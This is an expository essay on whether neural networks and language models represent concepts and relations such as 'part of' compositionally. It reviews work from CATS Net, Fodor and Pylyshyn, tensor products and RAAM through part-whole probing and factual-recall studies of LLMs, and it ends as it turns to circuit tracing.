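Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, designed CATS Net, in which sensory features must be learned before concepts because the network starts with an already trained ResNet50. CATS Net represents each category by a concept vector of only 20 numbers. One module turns this vector into signals that strengthen or weaken the units of a second module, which receives ResNet50's features for a photograph and outputs whether the photograph belongs to the category. Replacing the vector for "apple" with the vector for "dog" changes the second module from an apple detector into a dog detector.

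Training alternates between adjusting the two modules' weights and adjusting the concept vectors. Guo and colleagues trained 30 copies on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. On new photographs, accuracy for individual categories ranged from 86 to 100 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among vectors trained on a smaller set of 100 categories, those for animals, trees, fruit and furniture formed clusters. Some neighbours had similar shapes, such as snakes and worms, and others had similar colours, such as sweet peppers and sunflowers. Categories that often appear in the same scene, such as palm trees and the sea, were also close together.

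The network hardly needs concept vectors made of properties like shape and colour, though these patterns might suggest that it has them. When Guo and colleagues replaced the learnt vectors with fixed random ones, accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, to 94.4 per cent. A random vector for DOG is an arbitrary code that can't usefully contain FLUFFY, and the weights applied to it determine which features count as evidence for a dog. The random vectors did much worse only when the researchers reduced each module to a single layer, with an accuracy of 79.3 per cent compared with 95.4 per cent for learnt ones. So the vector comes to store the content when the rest of the network has too little capacity to do so.

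Another experiment tested whether a network could acquire a concept from its vector alone. Guo and colleagues trained a teacher network on 100 categories and a student network on all but one of them, such as "apple". They then trained a third network to translate the teacher's vectors into the student's, and gave the student the translated vector for the missing category. Across 100 pairs, each with a different category missing, the students' accuracy on that category averaged 72.9 per cent. In a similar test using vectors derived from how words are used in text, accuracy was 74.7 per cent on categories whose images the network had never trained on.

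The student's weights didn't change when it received the new vector, so it must have recognised apples by combining features it already had in a new way. This is the clearest case here of existing features producing a new concept, but those features may not have been simpler than the concept. An image network such as ResNet50 usually learns from labelled photographs of many objects, so it may already have had features for apples or very similar fruit before CATS Net was trained. In that case, the concept vector would have selected a whole that ResNet50 had already learnt instead of assembling one from parts. Repeating the experiment with an image network that had never encountered the missing category would help distinguish these two possibilities.

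## What would make "part of" more than an association?

"Part of" on Stecher's diagram could describe several relations. A tail is part of a dog, but fluffiness is a property of dogs, and barking is something they can do. The representation FLUFFY may also be part of the representation DOG. A network that only associates DOG with TAIL, FLUFFY and BARKS, so that one tends to activate another, hasn't represented any of these relations.

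### A tail, a coat and an ability

The differences are easier to see with a particular dog.

| Statement | What it relates | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| This tail is part of Fido | An animal and a piece of it | Fido has lost his tail |
| Fido is fluffy | An animal and a property | Someone has shaved him |
| Fido can bark | An animal and an ability | He has lost his voice |
| FLUFFY is part of DOG | Two representations in a network | DOG carries no trace of FLUFFY |

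Shaving every dog wouldn't remove FLUFFY from an already trained network. The BARKS feature in the earlier examples tracked the sound of barking in a clip. A sleeping dog can bark even though it isn't barking, so a network could detect barking perfectly without representing that dogs can bark.

Mereology is the philosophical study of parts and wholes. *The Mereology of Concepts* (Righetti, 2024) applies it to concepts, on the simplifying assumption that a concept is a bundle of features and the features are its parts. A concept can then have parts that match no physical part of the thing. If sweetness is a feature of FRUIT, it is part of the concept, although it isn't a physical part of an apple. In this sense TAIL, FLUFFY and BARKS can all be parts of DOG, but the bundle doesn't record that only the tail is a physical part of the animal.

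A part of a physical part is usually part of the whole, so a claw that is part of a dog's paw is also part of the dog. Concepts don't always work this way. Carrying people is part of CAR, and CAR is part of CAR BOMB, but carrying people isn't part of CAR BOMB. Righetti's solution is to distinguish two operations, forming a concept from its features, as in DOG, and combining finished concepts, as in PET FISH. These operations differ on two of the four principles that the philosopher Kit Fine proposed for telling kinds of wholes apart.

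| Principle | Formation | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| A whole with one part is identical to that part | Holds | Holds |
| Grouping the parts makes no difference | Holds | Fails |
| Repeating a part makes no difference | Holds | Holds |
| Reordering the parts makes no difference | Holds | Fails |

If MAMMAL consists of WARM-BLOODED and NURSING, then forming DOG from MAMMAL and BARKS gives the same bundle of features as forming it from WARM-BLOODED, NURSING and BARKS. But order affects what a combination means. A "tool weapon" is mainly a weapon, while a "weapon tool" is mainly a tool, perhaps one for repairing weapons. Grouping also matters, because incompatible features can cancel. Suppose NOISY and SILENT remove each other. Combining a noisy concept with a silent one removes both features, and adding a third concept that includes SILENT then brings SILENT back. Combining all three at once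 leaves no SILENT.

Vector addition follows the same principles as Righetti's formation, except that repetition counts. If MAMMAL and PET each contribute FLUFFY, their sum contains FLUFFY twice. In both operations, the order of FLUFFY and BARKS makes no difference, and nothing marks one as a property and the other as an ability. So FLUFFY and BARKS can be parts of DOG in a legitimate sense even if the propositional claim is false.

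Righetti also describes the knowledge view, a richer account from psychology in which a concept is a small theory that connects its features. A bird's wings and feathers explain how it flies, and flying explains how it can nest in trees. A DOG concept of this kind would have to represent features and the relations between them.

### Containing FLUFFY or leading to it

The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis (1999) distinguished two ways in which one concept can depend on others. On the containment model, a concept literally has the others as parts, so DOG can't be active unless its parts are active too. On the inferential model, DOG has no such parts, but someone who thinks of something as a dog is disposed to infer that it is fluffy or can bark.

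The containment and inferential models can be hard to tell apart in a network. Suppose it represents a dog as (1, 0, 0), a cat as (0, 1, 0) and a frog as (0, 0, 1), and a FLUFFY unit in the next layer has weights of 0.8, 0.9 and 0. The dog's vector activates that unit at 0.8, but the vector is an arbitrary code, and the information about fur is in the weights. This fits the inferential model, as do the copies of CATS Net that worked with random concept vectors. Yet the unit computes a dot product, the same operation that researchers use to read a contained feature out of a vector.

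We can distinguish the two cases with the earlier test, training a fluffiness classifier without any dogs. The classifier should still work on dogs if the animals' vectors share a FLUFFY component, but not if each animal has an arbitrary code.

Neither model requires a network to represent how DOG is related to BARKS. DOG could contain BARKS, or lead to it, whether dogs bark or only fear barking. An inferential account would satisfy the propositional claim only if the network inferred something as specific as "this animal can bark".

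### Links and propositions in human learning

Psychologists have long disputed whether people learn links or propositions. On the link view, hearing a bell before each meal strengthens the connection between the representations of the bell and food, until the first automatically activates the second. This connection has a strength, but it can't be true or false. A proposition such as "the bell announces food" specifies how the two are related and can serve as a premise for further reasoning. *Concepts as plug & play devices* (Shea, 2022) quotes Halford and colleagues' remark that an associative link can't be an argument to another association. A system with only a link between DOG and BARKS would not represent the fact that dogs bark, so it couldn't attach a reason to that fact.

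Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond argued in *The propositional nature of human associative learning* (2009) that even simple associative learning in people depends on high-level cognitive processes and produces propositional knowledge. Stecher's general definition of assembly fits this position because it requires content about how the constituents relate. His DOG example, a simple association from co-occurrence, fits the link view better.

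Both views can explain the results of many experiments. If a patient in a story has an allergic reaction after eating two foods together, people rate each food as a weaker cause than a food the patient ate by itself. Links could explain this if the two foods' links to the reaction shared a limited amount of strength. Reasoning could also explain it if people concluded that the foods must share responsibility for the reaction.

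*Associations and Propositions* (McLaren, Forrest and colleagues, 2014) accepts that people learn propositions but argues that they also learn links. Its first example is the sea slug *Aplysia*, which learns by strengthening or weakening the synapses between its sensory and motor neurons. At least one animal therefore learns through links, and it would be surprising if only slugs did.

In their own experiment, McLaren and colleagues tested whether cues compete when people have little chance to reason. Participants pressed a key for whichever of two circles filled in. For some, the two previous positions predicted the next one with a probability of 2/3. For others, the colour of a square flashed beforehand predicted it with a probability of 3/4 on half the trials. A third group received both kinds of cue. Nobody told the participants about these patterns, and the trials came quickly. McLaren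 and colleagues report that the cues still competed, which counts against explaining all such competition by conscious inference. They also cite the Perruchet effect, in which people's conscious expectations and conditioned responses change in opposite directions. In the usual version, after a run of trials in which a tone came with a puff of air, people expect the puff less but blink more.

*A one-system theory that is not propositional* (2009), a commentary critical of Mitchell and colleagues, argued that the propositional and link-based approaches describe different levels, because propositional reasoning needs some basis and links could plausibly provide it. In their response to critics, *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than it solves* (2009), Mitchell and colleagues maintained that the evidence favours a single propositional system, and challenged dual-system theorists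 to describe their systems clearly enough to test.

The point about levels matters most for artificial networks, which consist entirely of weighted links. Whether these networks represent propositions depends on how the links are organised, and some ways of organising them are clearly not enough.

### Why a link isn't a constituent

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a causal link between two nodes in a network doesn't make one a constituent, or part, of the other. Suppose one node stands for "Fido is fluffy and Fido barks", and two others stand for the separate halves. If links run from the first node to the other two, activating it activates both, which corresponds to correctly inferring each half from the whole. But the node for "Fido barks" isn't part of the node for the conjunction, whereas the sentence "Fido barks" is part of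 the longer sentence.

A conventional computer can infer "Fido barks" from a stored conjunction by copying its second half, and the same rule works for every conjunction. The network needs separate links for each conjunction, so it might draw this inference correctly but fail at the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that the labels on the nodes don't affect how the network runs. Likewise, replacing "part-of" with "afraid-of" in the legend of Stecher's diagram wouldn't change any unit or weight.

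Their broader argument concerned what they called systematicity. As *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations* (Voegtlin and Dominey, 2005) explains it, a system that can represent "John loves the girl" should also be able to represent "The girl loves John", which has the same constituents in different roles. A set of active nodes for DOG, BITES and MAN can't distinguish a dog biting a man from a man biting a dog. Separate nodes for DOG-AS-BITER and DOG-AS-BITTEN would solve that problem, but nothing would then mark the two as the same concept. Shea makes this objection to a proposal, based on brain imaging, that different brain areas represent the dog as agent and as patient. Under this proposal, both patterns point to shared content stored elsewhere, but this doesn't explain how the brain would construct the role-specific patterns from that content.

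Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) raise a similar doubt about describing a network as a catalogue of feature directions. They note that most computer programs contain data structures far more complex than sets or bags, so a network's representations may also have more complex structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have such structure by implementing a conventional symbolic system, but left open how anyone would recognise a network that did.

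### Composition without visible parts

The philosopher Tim van Gelder replied in 1990 that constituents don't have to be visible in the whole. In what he called concatenative composition, the whole contains its parts as a sentence contains its words. Functional composition requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering the parts from the whole.

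A single number can encode the words of a sentence and their order. Let 1 stand for "dog", 2 for "bites" and 3 for "man", and use these codes, in word order, as the exponents of the first three primes. "Dog bites man" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "man bites dog" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. No digit in 2,250 stands for the dog, but factorising the number recovers every word and its position.

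Paul Smolensky's tensor products, also from 1990, do something similar with vectors. Each fact consists of a role and a filler, such as CAN and BARK. Their tensor product, CAN⊗BARK, is a table of every entry in the role vector multiplied by every entry in the filler vector. The network represents several facts by adding their tables.

Let the roles be HAS = (1, 0) and CAN = (0, 1), and the fillers FUR = (1, 2) and BARK = (3, 1). The plain sum HAS + FUR + CAN + BARK is (5, 4), which is the same however we pair the roles with the fillers. The tensor products keep the pairing:

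| Representation | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| HAS⊗FUR | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| CAN⊗BARK | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| HAS⊗FUR + CAN⊗BARK | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| HAS⊗BARK + CAN⊗FUR | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

We recover what fills a role by multiplying each row by the matching entry of the role vector and adding the results. For HAS, the third line of the table gives 1 × (1, 2) + 0 × (3, 1) = (1, 2), which is FUR. For CAN, it gives BARK.

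With these roles, each filler simply has its own row, much like a form with labelled boxes. The method also works when the fillers are spread over the whole table. Let HAS = (0.6, 0.8) and CAN = (0.8, −0.6), which have length 1 and are at right angles. HAS⊗FUR + CAN⊗BARK now has the rows (3, 2) and (−1, 1), neither of which is FUR or BARK. But for HAS, the same procedure gives

0.6 × (3, 2) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (1, 2),

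which is FUR again. This is functional composition, and a layer with fixed weights can carry it out because it needs only weighted sums. (If the roles overlap, the reading needs the same kind of correction as overlapping features do.)

A tensor product can therefore represent a tail as one of Fido's parts, fluffiness as a property and barking as an ability, for instance as PART⊗TAIL + PROPERTY⊗FLUFFY + ABILITY⊗BARK. For a dog that fears barking, the network would replace ABILITY with FEARS and keep the same BARK. Rumelhart's network also had separate units for relations such as "can" and "has", but the researchers switched on one of them for each question. A tensor product representation can hold several relations at once.

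Two fillers in the same role are still simply added together, because HAS⊗FUR + HAS⊗TAIL equals HAS⊗(FUR + TAIL). This sum is enough to list what dogs have. Representing long fur and a short tail, however, requires giving each filler its own roles and fillers, which makes the tables grow quickly.

### Keeping the representation small

A role vector of 10 entries and a filler vector of 1,000 produce a table of 10,000 entries. If each filler is itself such a table, the result has 100,000 entries, and another level of nesting brings it to a million. Voegtlin and Dominey regard this exponential growth as a serious obstacle to representing highly structured concepts. They add that Smolensky's system couldn't learn its representations, so someone had to define them in advance.

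Some later models avoid the growth by compressing the table. Shea describes models that use circular convolution, which adds up the table's entries along diagonals that wrap around the edges, so that the result is no longer than the vectors that went into it. For vectors with two entries,

(*a*, *b*) ⊛ (*c*, *d*) = (*ac* + *bd*, *ad* + *bc*).

With the roles HAS = (1, 0) and CAN = (0, 1), HAS⊛FUR + CAN⊛BARK is (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (2, 5). Swapping the fillers gives (5, 2), so even a vector of two numbers can distinguish the two pairings.

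Recovery is no longer exact. Undoing HAS returns (2, 5) instead of FUR's (1, 2), because the other fact gets mixed in. The network then compares this result with the known fillers. The cosine is 0.997 with FUR and 0.65 with BARK, so it picks FUR. Undoing CAN returns (5, 2), whose cosine is 0.998 with BARK and 0.75 with FUR. In a large structure, the interference could make the network pick the wrong filler.

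Jordan Pollack's Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM), also from 1990, learns its own compression. An encoder turns two vectors into one vector the same size as either one, and a decoder learns to restore the original two. The compressed vector can then serve as one half of a larger structure. Pollack trained a network with 10 hidden units on seven phrases divided into their grammatical parts. It could then encode and decode 31 structures that weren't in its training set, although 12 of them were ungrammatical.

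Voegtlin and Dominey consider 31 a small number, given how many structures the same elements could form. They blame the training method and replace Pollack's nonlinear units with linear ones trained by Oja's rule. They report a capacity orders of magnitude higher. The new network can also add learned representations together to form new structures. So the size objection rules out the full tensor product for deep structures, but not role-filler structure in general.

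### Whether the constituents do any work

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised a different objection in 1990. A conventional computer that stores "Fido is fluffy and Fido barks" also has to store "Fido barks", which can then have its own effects. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that in a network, only the activations present can cause anything. In the second tensor-product example, those activations are 3, 2, −1 and 1. The vector for FUR isn't among them, so by their argument it can't cause anything.

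One reply is that a later layer can respond to the combination of activations that equals FUR. Suppose the layer adds the two rows with weights 0.6 and 0.8. If we replace FUR with SCALES = (2, 0), the rows change from (3, 2) and (−1, 1) to (3.6, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.6). All four activations are different, but the reading for HAS changes to (2, 0) and the reading for CAN is still BARK. The network's answers about the animal's covering would depend on the filler of HAS, but its answers about the animal's abilities would not.

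This reply works only if the later weights exist. In a network without them, a researcher can calculate the decomposition into HAS⊗FUR and CAN⊗BARK, but the network doesn't use it, and Fodor and McLaughlin are right about that network. There is some evidence that networks can use compressed structure directly. Voegtlin and Dominey cite work in which networks turned the RAAM code for an active sentence into the code for its passive form without first unpacking the words. Lars Niklasson and van Gelder argued that such operations are sensitive to structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had demanded.

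Shea has almost the opposite reservation about these models, which are designed so that DOG comes out the same whether the dog bites or is bitten. But people who imagine the two scenes picture the dog differently in each, just as APPLE brings different things to mind in APPLE TREE and APPLE CRUMBLE. Shea tentatively suggests that the rich information behind DOG includes a dimension that distinguishes agent from patient, so that the dog's role determines which version is used. In a complete account of DOG, the constituents would have to stay recognisable across contexts while their details adapt.

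### A network with built-in roles

DORA (Discovery of Relations through Analogy) is a network designed to model how people reason by analogy. Its designers gave it units for roles, fillers and their pairings. *Modelling Compositionality and Structure Dependence in Natural Language* (Kaushik, 2020) illustrates its four layers with the proposition that dogs bite men.

At the top, one unit stands for the whole proposition that dogs bite men. It connects to two role-filler units, one for dogs as the biters and one for men as the bitten. Each role-filler unit connects to a unit for its role and a unit for its filler. The role and filler units connect to a bottom layer of semantic features, such as those describing dogs. The unit for "dogs" can also take part in the proposition that men bite dogs, through a different role-filler unit.

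While processing a proposition, DORA keeps its role-filler pairs separate by activating them at different times. The unit for a role fires, followed immediately by the unit for its filler, and the other pair fires later. A feature that both fillers share can therefore be active for each in turn without the two fillers being mixed up. For "dogs can bark", DORA would need one pair, with the ability to bark as the role and dogs as the filler.

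DORA shows that a system of units and links can represent how things relate, but it is weaker evidence that such structure arises by itself. DORA learns its predicates from unstructured lists of features, but its designers chose the division into layers. Kaushik also notes that learning predicates for sentences in natural language remains an open problem, and so uses DORA only to study how it represents and matches structures. The propositional claim requires only that the network represent the relation. A critic could say that DORA implements a symbolic system, which Fodor and Pylyshyn always accepted a network could do, but that wouldn't count against the claim.

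### Testing for constituents in ordinary networks

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary image networks have constituents of the kind Fodor described. They drew on his 1998 list of conditions, under which concepts must, among other things, apply to things in the world, be constituents of one another, and act as causes and effects.

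The images were artificial so that their constituents would be known exactly. Each of the 18 categories had an invented name and combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (oval, rectangle or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. A "dax", for example, consists of clean ovals in a horizontal layout. Each category had 1,000 training images. Some differences were hard to see. When 150 people sorted new images, the majority answer was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing.

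Lovering and Pavlick tested five models. They left the weights of three pretrained models unchanged: a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet and a vision transformer from CLIP. They trained the other two, a ResNet and a four-layer convolutional network, from scratch on only the new images. For each model, they trained one linear classifier to name the category and others to detect the constituents. To remove a constituent, they found the direction that best separated its possible values, such as the three layouts, and collapsed the activations along it.

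| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | If only the shape in the image changes, does the category name change correctly? | Passed, with about 98 per cent accuracy |
| Reusable types | Does a detector trained on some categories work on others? | Largely passed |
| Modularity | After the researchers remove layout, can detectors still find shape and outline, but not layout? | Largely passed |
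| Causality | After they remove layout, does the category classifier have to guess the layout, but nothing else? | All five models failed |

Grounding was weaker when models could use colour as a shortcut. In one version, 99 per cent of each category's training images had the same colour. On new images where colour no longer helped, the three pretrained models were still right about 75 per cent of the time and did better than the models trained from scratch.

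To test for reusable types, the researchers trained a layout detector on three categories that differed only in layout, all with clean ovals. On categories with other shapes or outlines, it was correct about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Detectors trained on 15 of the 18 categories did better on the remaining three. These models therefore represent HORIZONTAL in much the same way whether it occurs with ovals or rectangles. In the modularity test, removing one constituent usually left detection accuracy for the others above the researchers' pass mark of 75 per cent, though detectors trained on few categories sometimes lost accuracy on those other constituents too.

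The causal test produced a different result. With layout removed, the category classifier still got the layout right far more often than chance, although it should have confused a dax with categories that differ from it only in layout. Removing more directions didn't help, because accuracy then fell for all the constituents together.

Both results are possible if a model carries the same information twice, and the detector uses one copy while the category classifier uses the other. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the models may represent the whole combination as a separate symbol, alongside OVAL and HORIZONTAL, and that the category classifier uses only that symbol. In the dog example, a detector could find FLUFFY in the same vector as DOG even though FLUFFY didn't contribute to the answer "dog".

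The failure could also be due to the tools. The method could remove only linear information, and in the main test it removed only one direction. Lovering and Pavlick expect that newer methods might give different results. They also trained the category classifier themselves and placed it after the model's final output, so the test shows which information that classifier used but does not show how the model's own earlier layers had combined shape with layout.

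Lovering and Pavlick made a first attempt to examine those layers. If the constituents produce the category, they should appear in earlier layers, and errors about them should lead to errors about the category. The constituents did appear earlier, and accuracy on the categories was close to the product of the accuracies on their constituents, so that constituent accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, for instance, would predict 0.68 for the category. But until the final layer, the errors mostly didn't match on individual images, except possibly in CLIP's transformer. When a detector mistook an oval for a rectangle, the category classifier often made a different mistake or none. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, because if neither classifier can tell ovals from rectangles in an early layer, the errors of both will be random and won't match.

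Even a model that passed all four tests might not satisfy the propositional claim. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that their categories are simple conjunctions, in which the order of the constituents doesn't matter. A dax is oval, horizontal and clean, but the task doesn't require a model to represent that "oval" describes each shape while "horizontal" describes a relation among the shapes.

### What the propositional claim requires

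To represent how barking relates to dogs, a network would have to do all of the following:

1. Distinguish the relations. Its activity must differ between "dogs can bark" and "dogs fear barking", although both involve DOG and BARK.
2. Reuse the constituents. A method that reads BARK from the representation of one of these facts should also work on the other.
3. Keep the pairings apart when several facts are active, so that it treats the tail as a part, fluffiness as a property and barking as an ability.
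4. Recover the fillers with its own weights. A classifier that a researcher has added doesn't show that the network can do this.
5. Base its answers on the relation. If a researcher changes CAN to FEARS inside the network and leaves BARK alone, its answer about whether dogs can bark should change, and its answer about whether they have tails should not.
6. Handle new pairings. If it can represent dogs chasing cats, it should be able to represent cats chasing dogs without separate training on that combination.
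7. Keep the fact as lasting knowledge about dogs, so that it's available when the dog in the picture is silent or when there is no picture.

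## Do language models represent how attributes and parts relate to a dog?

Language models have a better chance than image networks of learning how attributes and parts relate to a dog, because they train on many sentences that state these relations. A sentence can say that a tail is part of a dog, that dogs can bark or that they fear fireworks, whereas a photograph can show a dog with a tail but can't state how the two are related.

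A correct answer to "Can dogs bark?" is still weak evidence for the propositional claim, because "dog" and "bark" occur together so often that an association between them would produce the same answer. So researchers have looked for questions that association alone can't answer, and have traced how models arrive at their answers.

### Whether the dog is part of the tail

Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, tested whether language models treat the part-whole relation as antisymmetric. If a tail is part of a dog, the dog isn't part of the tail. A model can't tell which statement is true just by associating TAIL with DOG, since both statements contain the same two words.

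The examples of wholes and their parts came from two sources. The McRae feature norms, in which 725 people described 541 everyday concepts, supplied 424 wholes with 998 parts. ConceptNet, a database of commonsense relations, supplied 576 wholes with 1,026 parts, which tend to be more technical. The models were GPT-4 and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

In the first test, the researchers asked the models questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" and, separately, had them judge the corresponding statements true or false. Whenever a model was right, they gave it the reversed version. They counted a pair as correct only if the model got both versions right. The reversal is essential because all the original pairs were real parts and wholes. A model that always answered "yes" would get every original question right and every reversed one wrong.

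The models mostly did well on the original versions, but both Llama models did badly when the reversed versions also counted. GPT-4 did best, though on the ConceptNet pairs it passed only 69 per cent of the time with questions and 66 per cent with statements.

The models were much better at listing parts. GPT-4 produced 11,627 parts for 847 objects, and 97.5 per cent of those in a hand-checked sample were correct. The chat version of Llama produced 4,242 usable parts, with an accuracy of 92.9 per cent. But when Proietti and Lenci turned these lists into questions, GPT-4 passed both versions for only 81 per cent of the parts it had listed, or 75 per cent when they used statements instead of questions. Llama failed on most of the parts it had listed. A model can therefore include "tail" in a list of a dog's parts and then get one of the two questions about dogs and tails wrong.

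A model's answers to such questions also depend on how well it follows instructions, so the second test used probabilities. Proietti and Lenci compared the probabilities the two Llama models assigned to pairs of sentences such as "The wheel is a part of the car" and "The car is a part of the wheel". The correct sentence was more probable for about 75 per cent of pairs. For unrelated objects, such as a zebra and a table, neither order was consistently more probable.

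That control doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Many things have wheels, so a model might favour any sentence in which "wheel" is the part, whatever the whole is. Comparing "The wheel is a part of the dog" with "The dog is a part of the wheel" would show how much of the 75 per cent comes from the word "wheel" alone.

### A direction for "part of"

In their third test, Proietti and Lenci looked for the relation in the fixed vectors that the Llama models use for words at their input and output. If there were a single direction for PART-OF, TAIL − DOG and WHEEL − CAR would point roughly the same way. For each of 1,742 pairs, they averaged the differences over all the other pairs and took the dot product of this average direction with the pair's own difference.

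Random pairs scored 0 on average. Depending on the model and layer, 69 to 73 per cent of the real pairs scored above 0, but only 10 to 14 per cent scored higher than every random pair. So there is some common direction, but it is weak.

They then calculated a separate direction for each of four categories. The table shows the average scores for the chat model's output vectors.

| Pairs tested | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
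|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

The direction that links mammals to their parts is nearly useless for linking vehicles to theirs. Proietti and Lenci conclude that the models represent parts of mammals and parts of vehicles separately, with no general relation that covers both.

Repeated words may partly explain the high scores within each category. The 51 vehicle pairs came from seven vehicles, so many of the differences subtract the same vector. Suppose every word's vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The dot product of WHEEL − CAR and DOOR − CAR is then 1, because both contain −CAR, while the dot product of WHEEL − CAR and TAIL − DOG is 0. Pairs within a category would therefore line up better than pairs from different categories even if the model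 represented nothing about parts.

### Why the competence is "quasi-semantic"

Proietti and Lenci use the term "quasi-semantic" because the models only partly grasp the relation. The models produce correct parts and usually favour the correct order, but they don't reliably draw one of the simplest inferences that "part of" allows. Their success also depends on wording, since the Llama models did worse with true-or-false statements than with questions about the same facts. The researchers suggest that text may convey the relation only partly, because people's understanding of parts is based on physical experience.

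It is hard to say how large the gap between models and people is, because the study has no human scores on the same questions and some items are debatable. "Part of" has several senses. A footstool is part of some sofas, and English speakers can also say that the dog is part of the mammals. GPT-4 and Llama 2 both date from 2023, and much stronger models have appeared since, so current models may not make these errors as often.

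A more basic limitation is that the vector analysis covers only the fixed vectors at the model's input and output, so it can't detect a relation that the layers in between compute from a whole sentence.

### How a model recalls an attribute

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined those layers while GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) completed sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly.

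The model first adds information to the vector at the last token of the subject. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "suit", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88 per cent when the researchers switched off a run of early feed-forward layers at that token, but by less than 30 per cent when they switched off attention layers instead.

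Next, attention carries information about the relation from words such as "is owned by" to the last token of the sentence. Attention from that token then retrieves the attribute from the subject. Geva and colleagues worked out this order by blocking the last token's attention to particular words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent, with the largest effect in the middle to upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

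The last step does more than copy the subject's strongest attribute. For 68.2 per cent of the sentences given to GPT-2, the final answer was the highest-scoring word in the vector that at least one attention layer added to the last token. The same word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector.

If the model processes "dog" as it does "Iron Man", the vector for "dog" comes to encode "bark", "fur", "tail" and many other words, and the rest of the sentence determines which one the model retrieves. The model would then be going from DOG to BARKS, as Rumelhart's network does, rather than assembling DOG from its attributes.

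The gathered words also look like plain associations. The list for "Iron Man" doesn't mark armour as something he wears or Marvel as the company that publishes him. However, a list of words only approximates a vector's contents, so the vector could contain distinctions that the list leaves out. In this account, the model uses the relation mainly to choose among the attributes. This leaves open whether it does so systematically or has to learn a separate response for each combination of subject and relation.

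### One linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found evidence of a systematic method for some relations. They approximated everything the model does between the subject's vector **s** in a middle layer and the prediction at the end with

LRE(**s**) = β*W*ᵣ**s** + *b*ᵣ,

where LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The matrix *W*ᵣ and the vector *b*ᵣ belong to the relation *r* and are the same for every subject. The number β makes the map steeper, to correct for a tendency to underestimate changes in the output.

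Suppose the model represents a dog as (2, 1) and a cat as (2, −1), and the output has one score each for "fur", "bark" and "meow". The map for coverings uses the first entry as the score for "fur". The map for sounds uses the second entry as the score for "bark" and its negative as the score for "meow". (Here β is 1 and *b*ᵣ is zero.)

| Animal | Output of the covering map | Output of the sound map |
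|---|---|---|
| Dog (2, 1) | (2, 0, 0), "fur" | (0, 1, −1), "bark" |
| Cat (2, −1) | (2, 0, 0), "fur" | (0, −1, 1), "meow" |

Both columns use the same vector for the dog and differ only in the map. A network like this would represent the relation in the operation it applies to DOG, so the DOG vector would not have to contain a label such as CAN.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated each map from eight examples of a relation, without training it to give correct answers. For each example, they measured how the model's final vector changed when each entry of the subject's vector changed slightly, then averaged these measurements to get *W*ᵣ. They tested the map on other subjects and counted it as successful when its top word matched the first token of the model's own answer.

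The researchers tested 47 relations, including facts about famous people, the colours of fruit and the grammar of words. For 48 per cent of them, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For some of the others, it failed almost completely. GPT-J could correctly name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6 per cent of its answers. The map for what people do with a tool also did poorly. The researchers suggest that a relation is harder to represent this way when its answers come from a very large set, such as people's names.

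To test whether the model used what the maps had captured, they ran them backwards. To change Miles Davis's instrument from the trumpet to the guitar, they calculated

Δ**s** = *W*ᵣ⁻¹(**o**′ − **o**),

where **o** is the output for "trumpet" and **o**′ is the output for "guitar", and added Δ**s** to his vector. (In practice they used an approximate inverse, because small errors can ruin an exact one.) For almost all the relations, such edits succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answers. In the example with the animals, changing the dog's second entry from 1 to −1 makes the sound map return "meow", while the covering map still returns "fur". A demanding version of the experiment would check that each edit left the answers for other relations alone in this way.

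Proietti and Lenci searched for a PART-OF direction, a fixed difference between parts and wholes, which amounts to a map with only the *b*ᵣ term. Hernandez and colleagues tried such a map for comparison, and it matched the models much less well than the full version. A model could therefore lack a single PART-OF direction and still have one linear map from wholes to parts. But the maps were tested on how well they predicted a single answer, and a dog has many parts, so the method would need adapting before it could settle whether models have such a map.

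### A circuit for opposites

Linear maps summarise a computation without identifying the features that carry it out. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to identify these features with transcoders, the sparse replacements for feed-forward layers that Ding and colleagues used in vision models. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

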